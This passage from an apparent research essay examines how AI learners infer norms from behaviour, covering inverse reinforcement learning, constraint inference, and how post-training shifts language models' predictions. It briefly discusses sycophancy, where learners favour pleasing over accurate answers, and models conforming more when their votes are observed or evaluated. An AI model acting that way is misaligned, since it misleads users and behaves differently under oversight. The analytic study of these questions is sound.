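Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward a person can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and β is how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows their choices approach perfect optimisation. Researchers call this "Boltzmann rationality", after a formula in statistical mechanics (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*). *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a common way to fit the model, which is to write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as time on the road and distance from other cars. The program adjusts the weights until the drivers in its model accumulate as much of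 each feature as the real drivers do.

### Eighty per cent of drivers

Suppose 80% of the drivers on a certain road exceed the speed limit. If each driver simply chooses whether to speed, the formula gives

ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 = β × [*Q*(speed) − *Q*(keep to the limit)].

The data determine only the product. If β is 1, the reward gap is 1.39, and if drivers are ten times as reliable, it is 0.139. Even with β fixed at 1, drivers with quite different motives would produce the same gap:

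| | Mild wish to speed, no norm | Strong wish to speed, held back by a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from speeding | 1.39 | 5.00 |
| Cost to the driver of breaking a norm | 0 | 3.61 |
| Reward gap | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Share who speed on this road | 80% | 80% |
| Share who would speed if no norm applied | 80% | 99% |

No amount of data from this road could show which description is right, but observing the same drivers elsewhere might help. If 99% of them drove that fast on a similar road where nobody minded, something must have been holding them back on the first one. Similarly, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) found in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* that observing agents in different groups reliably separates what the agents want for themselves from how much they care about others.

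Other people's reactions to an action are more direct evidence of a norm than the action itself. If passengers regularly complained when a driver sped, for example, that would suggest a norm against speeding. *NormGym* (2026), which tests whether artificial agents can learn norms, relies on this difference. Compliance narrows down the candidate norms, while sanctions show directly what a community forbids.

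Fines show that the law forbids speeding, though Sripada and Stich would add that a law alone is not a norm. Drivers' responses to fines are evidence of how much they want to speed, on balance. If cameras that cost a speeding driver $10 per trip on average cut speeding from 80% to 50%, the log-odds fall from 1.39 to zero, so the drivers' net wish to speed is worth about $10. That figure combines the wish to speed with any norm against it, and the drivers' response to the fines doesn't separate the two.

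The people who hold the norm may not be the drivers. Families who live beside the road may strongly object to speeding, while commuters from elsewhere feel no reluctance to speed. IRL could then describe the commuters perfectly and still miss the norm, because nobody recorded the driving of the people who hold it.

A car that adopted the reward inferred from human drivers as its goal would speed more than they do. A perfect optimiser always takes the option with the higher reward, so it would speed on every trip, even if a norm had been holding the drivers back. This is descriptive bias, a learner's tendency to pick up what people do instead of what they ought to do. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can make the bias worse by turning a habit that people follow 80% of the time into a policy without exceptions.

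Inverse reinforcement learning still works well for much of driving. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites its success in predicting vehicles' paths and guiding self-driving cars in unfamiliar surroundings. We can learn a lot about how far a driver should stay from the kerb from what most drivers do. But norms matter most where people are often tempted to do what they shouldn't, and common behaviour is a worse guide in those situations.

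Researchers have long known that many rewards fit the same behaviour. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives the simplest example: if every action earns a reward of zero, all behaviour is optimal. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change what anyone prefers. Observing people in enough different environments removes much of the rest. Researchers can also add assumptions. In one recent approach, they can identify the reward exactly if they know a way of acting whose expected reward is zero in every state. But even if they knew the exact reward for each action, they still wouldn't know how much of it came from a norm.

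### Wishes and mistakes

So far the drivers have at least tended to do what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner could infer without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", meaning whatever process turns the person's wants into actions. A woman who always speeds could then be any of the following:

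- someone who likes speed and chooses the action with the highest reward
- someone who hates speed and chooses the action with the lowest reward
- someone who wants nothing and speeds regardless of the reward.

In the formula for the 80% of drivers, hating speed corresponds to a negative β, because −1 × −1.39 is also 1.39. In general, any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation.

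When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a short piece of extra code, so the theory that the woman hates speed is about as simple as the theory that she likes it. The theory that she wants nothing is probably simpler than any realistic account of her, which would have to say how much each bias affects each decision. It would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

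This last step is an argument, not a proof, because nobody has formally defined a "realistic" account. No sensible person would believe the reversed theory, but that supports Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion. People are confident that drivers don't systematically choose what they hate, and they can't have got this confidence just from watching behaviour, because the reversed theory predicts the same behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational, and that a machine would need some too. "Normative" here refers to standards of rationality, not to the rules of a group.

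Learning categories also requires prior assumptions, because the papaya buyer has to choose a hypothesis space before tasting anything. But if he chooses a bad one, he will eventually bite into a papaya he expected to be tasty and find that it isn't, whereas a learner that assumes the wrong planner may never make a wrong prediction. Inferring wants from behaviour is therefore harder than classification in one respect, though this difficulty applies to all wants, not only those that involve norms.

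### From a want to an ought

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of David Hume's claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". But what a driver wants is itself a fact about her, even if behaviour alone can't reveal it. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, apply Hume's point to the next step. Suppose IRL has correctly found that drivers want to speed. Someone might argue:

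1. Most drivers want to exceed the limit.
2. Therefore, a self-driving car ought to exceed the limit.

The premise describes people, but the conclusion is about what a car ought to do. Kim and colleagues hold that a normative conclusion needs at least one normative premise. The obvious one to add is "Machines ought to have our values", which would make the argument valid.

They object to this extra premise for two reasons. First, most people cheat a little, so machines that imitated them would do harm. Second, the premise is self-defeating, because people don't want to have all the values they observe in others. A man who speeds may disapprove of his neighbour's speeding and be horrified if a manufacturer makes every car on his street speed.

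Kim and colleagues call approaches that imitate human conduct or opinion "mimetic". One of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive messages after Twitter users sent it racist and misogynistic ones. A robotic wheelchair did better, learning from pedestrians to keep to the right and moving among people much as they did. But the same method might have produced a "demon wheelchair" that jostled everyone if the wheelchair had learned on a crowded New York street. The engineers made an ethical choice when they decided which pedestrians the wheelchair would learn from.

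Kim and colleagues would rather "anchor" machines in principles. One principle requires a person to be able to believe rationally that her reasons for acting would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Suppose she steals a watch from a shop because she wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would improve their security and she could no longer get away with it, so the theft is wrong.

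Observing behaviour is still useful. In some places it is wrong to push into a stream of traffic without waiting for a gap, while in others drivers expect it and make room. A car needs to know which kind of place it is in before it can apply the principle. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid in which the principles come from ethics and the learner supplies facts, including facts about what people accept.

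It isn't clear whether the principle permits speeding. Someone who speeds to get ahead of everyone else fails the test, since nobody gets ahead if everyone speeds. Someone who speeds to save five minutes may pass it, particularly on a road where 80% of drivers already speed and traffic flows smoothly. Kim and colleagues' two other principles, which concern welfare and respect for other people's autonomy, might rule out speeding because it endangers pedestrians. But whether speeding passes the first principle depends on the driver's reasons, which driving data don't show.

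Supporters of IRL could accept the argument about premises and choose a better premise, such as "Machines ought to help people get what they want, as long as this doesn't harm others". This doesn't imply that a car should copy drivers' faults, and it allows the wishes of the families beside the road to count. It needs a defence, but so do Kim and colleagues' principles, which they say come from logical analysis alone. If facts and logic can't produce an "ought", then the requirement to act only on reasons that everyone could share must also rest on something normative.

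The argument also doesn't rule out a more modest use of inference. A learner can discover that a town disapproves of speeding without deciding whether to go along with it. Knowing what a group disapproves of is nearly all a considerate newcomer needs when the rule is a pure convention, but it isn't enough when the rule might be unjust. Talat and colleagues made much the same objection to Delphi, so the problem is not specific to IRL.

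### Allowing for mistakes

Several proposals make IRL's model of people more realistic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) allows for false beliefs and temptation. It gives the example of a man who smokes every day but wishes he could stop. Standard IRL would infer that he likes smoking and would predict his behaviour fairly well.

One model of temptation divides the value of a reward *d* days away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures how impatient the person is. With *k* = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the person takes the $100. If the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31, the values are about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the $110, but on day 30 he changes his mind and takes the $100.

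Evans and colleagues tested the model on a character who had eaten twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. On the way to the café, the character had taken a long detour that avoided a doughnut shop. Standard IRL infers a preference for doughnuts. The model gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people agreed. Though narrow, that majority shows that many people don't assume that someone values most what he chooses most often. The method depends on researchers listing the right biases. If a driver speeds because she underestimates the danger, a model that includes only impatience will explain her behaviour wrongly.

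Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the biases from data instead. They simulated agents, some of them short-sighted or overconfident, that moved around a grid in search of rewards. A neural network then tried to learn how each agent planned and what it wanted. The researchers measured how much of the maximum reward an ideal planner would collect if it relied on the inferred wants:

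| What the program assumed about the agent | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| It plans perfectly | 67% |
| It is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Its planning is unknown, but its wants are known on some grids | 90% |
| Its planning is unknown but close to perfect | 86% |
| Its planning is unknown | 3% |

Every version that learned the planner also assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar grids. The last row shows that this assumption wasn't enough on its own. When the agent was a perfect planner, the program in the last row correctly predicted 72% of the agent's moves on new grids, compared with 64% for the program that assumed near-perfect planning. Yet the program with the better predictions had learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this can happen.

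The flexible method also recovered less of the reward when the agent planned perfectly. The neural network trained on some known wants recovered 87%, while an exact calculation of how such an agent plans recovered 98%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a neural network as the planner outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

People may also choose badly because they are still finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove what an observer can infer in that case. They begin with a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss from not having made the best choice all along shrinks towards zero. The observer can identify her best option by guessing that it is her latest choice, but can't in general tell how much better it is than the others. For example, an observer who sees a commuter settle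 on the coast road can't tell whether it saves her a minute or an hour.

The observer can recover more from a Boltzmann learner because the learner still takes worse options occasionally, and less often the worse they are. This result assumes that the learner's estimates of the rewards become accurate and that the observer knows how reliably the learner acts on them. The size of the gap between the options' rewards matters for norms because it limits how strong a wish a norm could be holding back.

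### Inferring the rule itself

A speed limit is perhaps better treated as a constraint on what drivers may do than as part of their reward. Scobee and Sastry assume the reward is known, for example that drivers want to arrive quickly, and look for prohibitions that would explain why drivers don't behave as expected from this reward alone. In their model, a permitted trip has probability proportional to exp(β*R*), where *R* is its total reward, and a forbidden trip has probability zero. Forbidding some trips therefore makes the remaining ones more probable. The best constraint is the one that rules out the most trips people would otherwise have taken without ruling out any they did take.

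Suppose drivers would go faster than 100 kilometres an hour on 80% of trips if there were no speed limit, and a learner sees ten drivers who all stay below that speed. The probability of this is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, if there is no limit, and 1 if there is a limit of 100 that everyone obeys.

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They first used walks without the obstacle to infer what the walkers wanted. The program then correctly inferred from the walks around the obstacle that something was in the middle of the floor, but it also inferred three constraints that didn't exist. In a simulation, it failed to detect a prohibition on moving diagonally backwards, because hardly anyone would have wanted to go that way.

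The method can learn a rule only if nobody in the data has broken it. One speeding driver rules out the speed limit, so on the road where 80% speed, the method would find no limit. Scobee and Sastry hope to relax this requirement. The method also treats what people *may* not do in the same way as what they *cannot* do. Scobee and Sastry mention both a legal speed limit and the limits of a car's engine, and the difference doesn't matter for their purposes. It matters for norms, because a driver can choose to break the speed limit but not the limits of the engine.

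The inference depends largely on knowing the reward in advance. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, so these algorithms generally assume that the learner can observe the rewards. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same assumption and a second one, that everyone in the data obeys the constraints. If the learner knew that drivers' wish to speed was worth 5, it could work out from the 80% figure that something was offsetting 3.61 of it, but the difficulty is finding out that the wish is worth 5.

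*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* allows for some violations. In its simulation, agents collect apples beside a river that needs regular cleaning, and a newcomer watches three experienced agents to learn their norms. As in the example of the seats, a norm is a function that returns 1 or 0, but here it labels an agent's whole history. Motivation is modelled separately, through a penalty that an agent subtracts from its ordinary reward for each violation. The agent weights this penalty by how likely it thinks the norm is. The newcomer works out how the others would behave under each of 68 candidate norms and updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem.

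When the others followed five norms, the newcomer became at least 95% sure of 83% of them on average, or roughly four. It also became that sure of roughly nine norms that did not exist, so only 32% of the norms it was that sure of were real. Some of the imaginary ones were "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, the newcomer sometimes concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted. The others had never moved at such times, but only because they always cleaned the river before it got that bad.

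The method assumes that the group shares its norms and mostly complies with them. This is reasonable for queuing, but less so for the drivers, most of whom break the speed limit. Acting on this assumption can also make it true. When three agents with no norms tried to learn norms from each other, they came to agree on some, many of which served no purpose. These became real norms of the group in the sense that the agents believed in them and were motivated to follow them. But the agents' behaviour doesn't settle whether anyone *ought* to follow a pointless rule.

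Explicit rules can also represent some norms that ordinary rewards can't. A standard reward depends only on the current state and action, but whether someone has broken a promise to pay within a week depends on what happened earlier. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes work in which Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz write norms in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when. Their algorithm infers from behaviour how important each norm is. Using temporal logic adds to the rules the learner can choose from, which helps if the right one was missing before.

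### Reasons behind wants

IRL also reveals little about why somebody wants something. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that this limits what a learner can predict. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but no one could have learned this from his behaviour, because he has never had the chance to run away from one. People can still guess it from other things he values, such as his health.

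He proposes that machines should make the same kind of inference. Suppose Miriam has a 20% chance of catching flu without a vaccine and a 10% chance with it, and having flu would be worth −10 to her. The vaccine is then worth 10 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 1 to her, even if she has never thought about it. Similarly, a learner that had correctly inferred that a driver slows down only to avoid fines could predict that she will speed where there are no cameras. If she slows down because she thinks speeding is wrong, she will probably keep to the limit there too.

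This method assumes that a person's values fit together as means and ends, and that the learner knows what the person believes. De Font-Reaulx treats values as psychological facts, and he leaves open what a machine should do when someone wants something because of a mistaken belief. If someone wants to smoke only because he thinks it is harmless, inferring perfectly what he wants doesn't settle whether the machine should give him a cigarette.

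*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single reward with several named values. Its program learns how well each action serves each value and how much weight each agent gives each value, then adds up the weighted scores. The paper tests the program on simulated firefighters and on route choice in a road network inspired by Shanghai's.

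An engineer can inspect these weights more easily than a single reward and see that one driver cares mostly about time and another about safety. But somebody has to choose the list of values beforehand, and the program is built on the assumption that these values mainly guide what agents do. A weighted sum also implies that enough time saved can make up for any loss of safety. Many norms don't work like that. For example, no saving in time makes it acceptable to drive along the pavement. The weights also reflect how much agents actually care about each value, and a driver may give safety less weight than she should.

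All these methods are meant to find something fairly stable inside the person. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that preferences are effects of social life, and that people construct them from their memories and their current situation. If that is right, the driver's wish to speed may itself come from years of watching other drivers. Dividing the reward gap into a personal wish and a social norm would then be partly artificial, although it could still help predict what drivers will do when the norm changes.

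### Norms as the target

Tan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should aim to meet the standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than to satisfy anyone's preferences. The people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards, with preferences serving only as evidence. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories. Their answers are evidence of what they would like, but they don't show that the chatbot should write the stories, because the stories' authors have a claim too.

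Tan and colleagues think that some existing methods already work this way. When raters compare a chatbot's answers, they usually judge how helpful or harmless each one is, rather than which one they would enjoy. Tan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that would respect the user's choices even when it can't tell which option is better, and that might refuse to help the user hurt someone.

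For cars, this would mean that drivers, cyclists and the families beside the road agree on how a self-driving car should behave. Driving data would still be useful for learning how to merge smoothly or how much room people expect. The proposal works only if the people affected can reach an agreement and somebody can decide fairly who they are. Hume's point still applies, because an agreement is also a fact, and a car ought to follow it only if fair agreements ought to guide machines. That premise needs defending, but it is much easier to defend than the premise that cars ought to do what 80% of drivers do.

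## What training on approval adds to training on behaviour

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. They first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which produces a base model. They then train it further on good answers to instructions and on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, which produces a post-trained model. The first stage teaches the model what people write, which includes a great deal about what others should and shouldn't do. A base model may therefore have learned much of what people approve of before the second stage teaches it. In that case, the second stage might only make the model give approved answers that it could have predicted anyway.

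Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, use a formula for what a standard form of approval training would ideally produce:

P_post(*x*) ∝ P_base(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/λ).

Here *x* is a possible answer, *r*(*x*) is a score that reflects how much raters would approve of it, and λ is how strongly the training penalises departures from the base model. Suppose a base model is continuing a story in which a man has just been insulted, and it gives a 60% probability to his hitting back and 40% to his walking away. If walking away scores 2 points higher and λ is 1, the odds of that ending rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 83%. An ending the base model would never produce keeps a probability of zero. In this ideal case, approval training only changes how often the model gives answers it could already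 give.

Approval training also changes what counts as a mistake. If 60% of men would hit back, the base model's forecast is correct when it matches that figure, just as the detective's list is correct when it matches what the shopper buys. Approval training rewards the ending that raters prefer even if few men behave that way, so a mismatch with real behaviour is no longer an error. That makes the new standard closer to the shopper's list. However, this describes how developers score the answers and doesn't show that the model wants anything.

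### Forecasting people's moves

If the second stage moves a model away from what people do, the model should become worse at predicting them. Shapira and colleagues tested this on 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. The models predicted 10,050 decisions people had made in games with several rounds. In the bargaining games, for example, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that lost value over time, and got nothing if they never agreed.

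For each decision, a model read the rules and the history of the game and gave a probability to each possible choice. The model whose probabilities correlated better with people's actual choices won the comparison. Shapira and colleagues left out pairs in which neither model predicted people even moderately well. They also compared the models on games that people play only once and on choices between two lotteries:

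| What the models predicted | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Buying from a seller who may lie about quality | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Two simple games, each repeated ten times | 81 | 13 |
| Simple games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 to 22 in the games with several rounds, while post-trained models won by 4.1 to 1 in the one-shot games and 2.2 to 1 in the lotteries. The size of the difference varied by game. Among the largest models, the median difference in correlation was 0.36 for bargaining but only 0.11 for the repeated simple games. The 235 multi-round comparisons aren't independent, since 97 involved Qwen models, but base models won most of the comparisons in every large family.

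The format of the questions doesn't explain the result. Base models still won by about five to one whether both models in a pair received the same plain text or both received the format designed for chatbots. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 105 to 3 even when the instructions were to predict what a human would do.

Shapira and colleagues think that behaviour over several rounds depends on retaliation, reputation and other responses to what has already happened, and that approval training makes a model less likely to predict these responses. Results from the first round, when there is no history yet, give this some support. Post-trained models won that round 61 to 32 in bargaining, but their leads in negotiation (39 to 33) and in the buying game (30 to 23) were small enough to be luck. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining and 56 to 1 in negotiation.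 Another possible reason for the difference is that the one-shot games are textbook examples, so post-training may have reinforced the textbook answers.

They also conclude that post-trained models keep the knowledge they need to predict people but express it less. They argue that a general loss of ability would have hurt these models in the one-shot games and lotteries too. That is a good argument against a *general* loss, but the models could still have lost some of what they knew about retaliation. If the knowledge is intact, it is odd that asking them directly to predict human behaviour did so little to bring it out.

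### Two meanings of "normative"

Shapira and colleagues say that approval training gives models a "normative" bias. They use the word both for what players should do according to game theory and for cooperative, fair conduct that raters would endorse. The two can conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so betrayal is the game-theoretic solution, but raters would presumably prefer cooperation.

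In the one-shot games, the post-trained models' forecasts were closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice, with an average correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.28 for base models. In a prisoner's dilemma, a shift towards that equilibrium would be a shift away from cooperation. The lotteries have even less to do with moral or social norms. One pair offered a 60% chance of $10 and otherwise $2, worth $6.80 on average, or an 80% chance of $7 and otherwise $1, worth $5.80 on average. Choosing the second lottery means a lower expected payoff, but it doesn't wrong anyone.

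Retaliation can enforce a norm. A player who loses money by rejecting a stingy offer may be punishing unfairness, like the players who paid to punish free-riders in the experiment that Sripada and Stich describe. If some of the refusals in the bargaining games were punishments for unfairness, post-trained models were worse at predicting how people enforce norms. Shapira and colleagues did not sort the decisions by motive, so their results don't show how many refusals were punishments.

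The results are good evidence that post-training changes which behaviour a model predicts, at least for models whose base versions are public, but not that it teaches a model more about which acts people approve of. A better test of that would be to give the base and post-trained versions of the same model the 555 everyday scenarios that Strimling and colleagues used, and see which came closer to people's ratings.

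### The pull towards an ideal

*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the two stages. It proposes that when a model names a typical value, such as how much television a person watches, its answer partly reflects what is common but is shifted towards what the model treats as ideal. Psychologists had already found this mixture in people.

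To control both the average and which hours counted as good, the researchers invented a hobby called "glubbing". They gave GPT-4 the number of hours that each of 100 people spent glubbing, drawn from a bell curve centred on 45, and a grade for each person. In one version, they described glubbing as healthy and gave better grades for more hours. In another, they gave better grades for fewer hours. When they asked for the average, GPT-4 was close to the true figure in every version. When they asked for the first number that came to mind, its answers moved towards the hours with better grades, although they hadn't asked for a good number of hours.

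The researchers then asked GPT-4 for the average, ideal and typical values of 500 real quantities, using separate conversations for the three kinds of value. The typical value was on the ideal side of the average for 304 of the 444 usable quantities, or 68%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

This second result has a simpler possible explanation. If nine drivers get no parking tickets and a tenth gets 20, the average is two, but nine of the ten are below it. The ideal number is zero, so an honest report of a typical driver would be on the ideal side of the average. In an earlier version of the study, *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), the ideal was below the average for 30 of the 36 quantities listed, including lies, computer crashes and minutes late for an appointment. Many of these probably have a few very high values that raise the average. The glubbing experiment avoids this problem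 because its bell curve is symmetrical and the researchers reversed which end was better.

Sivaprasad and colleagues also ran the test with real quantities on five Llama models, which are made by Meta, before and after post-training:

| Model | Base: share of answers on the ideal side | Post-trained: share on the ideal side |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 61% | 64% |
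| Llama 2, 70 billion | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 73% | 78% |

The base models average 62% and the post-trained models 69%, so about two-thirds of the excess over 50% was there before any training on approval. Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that the pull seems to come from the first stage and that training on human feedback strengthens it. In their summary of the work, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), they say more cautiously that they have separated the sources of the ideals only coarsely.

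The increase after post-training could have another cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes the failure in its title to post-training. Such a model might state correctly that one driver in ten gets parking tickets, yet answer "none" every time it is asked about a random driver. For quantities like parking tickets, a model that always gives the most common value will be on the ideal side more often than one whose answers vary, even if approval has had no effect on it.

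Approval training seems to reduce variety even where there is little to approve or disapprove of. Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* reports that models trained on human or synthetic preferences were less varied than base models and models trained only on instructions. One test was about which colours people associate with words. So the differences between a base model and a post-trained one are not always changes towards what people think is right.

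The pull toward the ideal can also be a mistake. In another test, GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated how many weeks patients with various symptoms would need to recover. In 26 of 35 cases, its estimate differed from its own average in the direction of its ideal, which was usually a shorter time. A hospital that planned its beds around these answers might discharge people too early. This is descriptive bias in reverse, because the model's idea of what would be good affects its report of what happens. Sivaprasad and colleagues also found that the models' ideals often clashed with human judgments.

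### Voting under other people's eyes

A norm usually comes with an audience that approves or disapproves. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tested whether a model's answers depend on such an audience. They told each of six models that it was in a meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display an apple or a banana. The model privately preferred one fruit, but the people it had consulted preferred the other. The researchers varied what the prompt said about the vote and ran each version 120 times.

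Four of the six models switched to the others' choice more often on a named ballot than on an anonymous one. Five did so more often when the vote would affect how others evaluated them. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the named ballot but conformed much more when there was an evaluation. Five models also conformed more when the others had already seen the room's walls and lighting, which is a reason to think the others might know better.

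Bito and colleagues call conformity "normative" when it serves to avoid conflict or gain acceptance, which matches neither of Shapira and colleagues' meanings. Nobody in the meeting thinks displaying an apple is wrong, and a model that votes for bananas only when people can see its name resembles a person who complies to avoid a reprimand. By contrast, when Gächter and colleagues gave people a pointless rule and left them alone, many followed it for its own sake.

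All six models were post-trained, so the experiment can't show that approval training caused the conformity. A base model's training text includes plenty of people who kept quiet in meetings, so it might continue the scene in the same way. The researchers also compared how the two kinds of pressure changed activity inside one Llama model, and suggest that they work through different mechanisms. But the prompts for the two kinds contained different sentences, which would change the activity anyway.

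### Examples and reasons

Raters' judgments are labels too, so approval training may add no more than a better set of examples, used to change what a model does as well as what it predicts. Developers can also try to teach a model the reasons behind the labels. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, presents a new version of the company's description of how its models should behave. The company says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI's models do not yet fully reflect the spec. The company has been exploring new training methods to help models learn the spec's core values and follow its principles, and will share the results in later updates.

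Labels might not be enough to teach one of the document's rules. Users may ask a model to argue for a point of view, but the model should not adopt one merely because it thinks they want to hear it. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers. In 950 pairs, the more accurate answer is also the more pleasing one, and the raters choose it. In the other 50, they choose the more pleasing answer 30 times and the more accurate one 20 times. The rule "choose the more pleasing answer" then fits 980 of the labels, while "choose the more accurate answer" fits 970. A learner that uses only the labels will favour the wrong rule, and more comparisons of the same kind will make it more confident. Explaining that people rely on these answers to make decisions would point the learner to the right rule.

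Better labels could do the same. If the raters checked the facts, they would choose the accurate answer in most of the 50 difficult cases, and the labels would then favour accuracy. This matters for the category view because the failure of careless labels shows only that the examples have to include cases where the candidate rules give different answers, not that labels in general are inadequate.

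Giving reasons doesn't remove this need. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the Model Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers. Several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A reader can learn from a document that honesty and kindness both matter, but won't know how much weight to give each without a case in which they conflict.

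Different reasons can affect people differently even when they have the same examples, as when children heard different explanations of why brides wear white. For language models, the glubbing experiment comes close to testing this, but its prompts gave GPT-4 both grades, which are labels, and medical advice, which is a reason, so the results don't show which one changed its answers. Giving some copies of the model only the grades and others only the advice would separate their effects.

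That would still test only what a model does with a prompt. To test training, researchers could train three identical copies of a base model on the same verdicts about a restaurant's ban on dogs. The first would get only the verdicts, the second would also get the reason for the ban, and the third would get an irrelevant remark of the same length instead of the reason. All three would then judge new cases, such as a guide dog or a noisy robot dog. Their verdicts would matter more than their explanations, since a model can learn to repeat a reason without using it.

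If the second copy did better, labels alone would not have been enough for that learner, but general-purpose inference could still explain its success. A reason is evidence about which rule the verdicts follow, and a Bayesian learner can use it like any other evidence. The researchers would also need a fourth copy, trained on extra verdicts about difficult cases instead of reasons. If it did as well as the second, labelled examples would be enough for this task. The advantage of reasons would then be that a restaurant owner can state one in a sentence, whereas finding all the difficult cases might take years.

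## Whether language models can learn an unfamiliar norm from a group's reactions

A restaurant owner can tell a language model that dogs are forbidden and why, but many groups never put their rules into words. A new care home worker may have to learn how residents line up for snacks, or who may change the television channel, by watching people and noticing when somebody objects. An AI system working there would have to do the same, and its training text would help little with rules unique to that home.

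### Norms as enforced classifications

*Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a norm as a shared classification that a group enforces. The group labels some behaviour punishable, and its members punish it even when it hasn't harmed them. Punishment can be as mild as mockery or criticism. If members punish reliably, selfish people avoid the behaviour too. The labels may come from a court or legislature, or they may exist only in what people do and punish, in which case a newcomer has to work them out by observation.

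This is close to the view that norms are ordinary categories. In the notation for the grandfather's chair, *f(x)* is 1 if the group would punish *x* and 0 if it wouldn't. A habit gets a 0 even if everyone has it, so a learner can know what is usual without knowing what the group forbids. Hadfield and colleagues use "normative competence" to mean the ability to notice sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust one's own conduct.

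Unlike Sripada and Stich, they don't assume that anyone follows a norm for its own sake. They still leave open why people take the trouble to punish. People may have an innate taste for punishing, fear being punished themselves if they let offenders off, or want to show that they still support the group's rules. When everybody obeys a norm, a newcomer sees no punishments and has the same difficulty as a program that infers constraints from behaviour alone.

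### Silly rules

Language models are good at predicting how appropriate Americans find behavior such as whistling in an elevator. But people have written a great deal about manners, so accurate predictions don't show that a model could learn a norm it had never come across. To test this, researchers use "silly rules", arbitrary norms that a group enforces even though they make no material difference to anyone. Dress codes and greetings are everyday examples. If researchers invent a rule, such as saying "drendal" instead of "and", a model that follows it must have learned it from the group.

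According to *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), silly rules also help keep a group's whole system of norms stable. They may do this by giving people frequent, low-stakes chances to see whether their neighbours still enforce rules.

Even when a rule is invented, a model's training data will have included similar ones, such as queues, one-way systems and reserved seats, which give it some information about what form the new rule might take. Silly rules also have no purpose to discover, so experiments with them can't test whether seeing a norm's purpose would help a model learn the norm faster or lead the model to question it.

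### Completing a pattern

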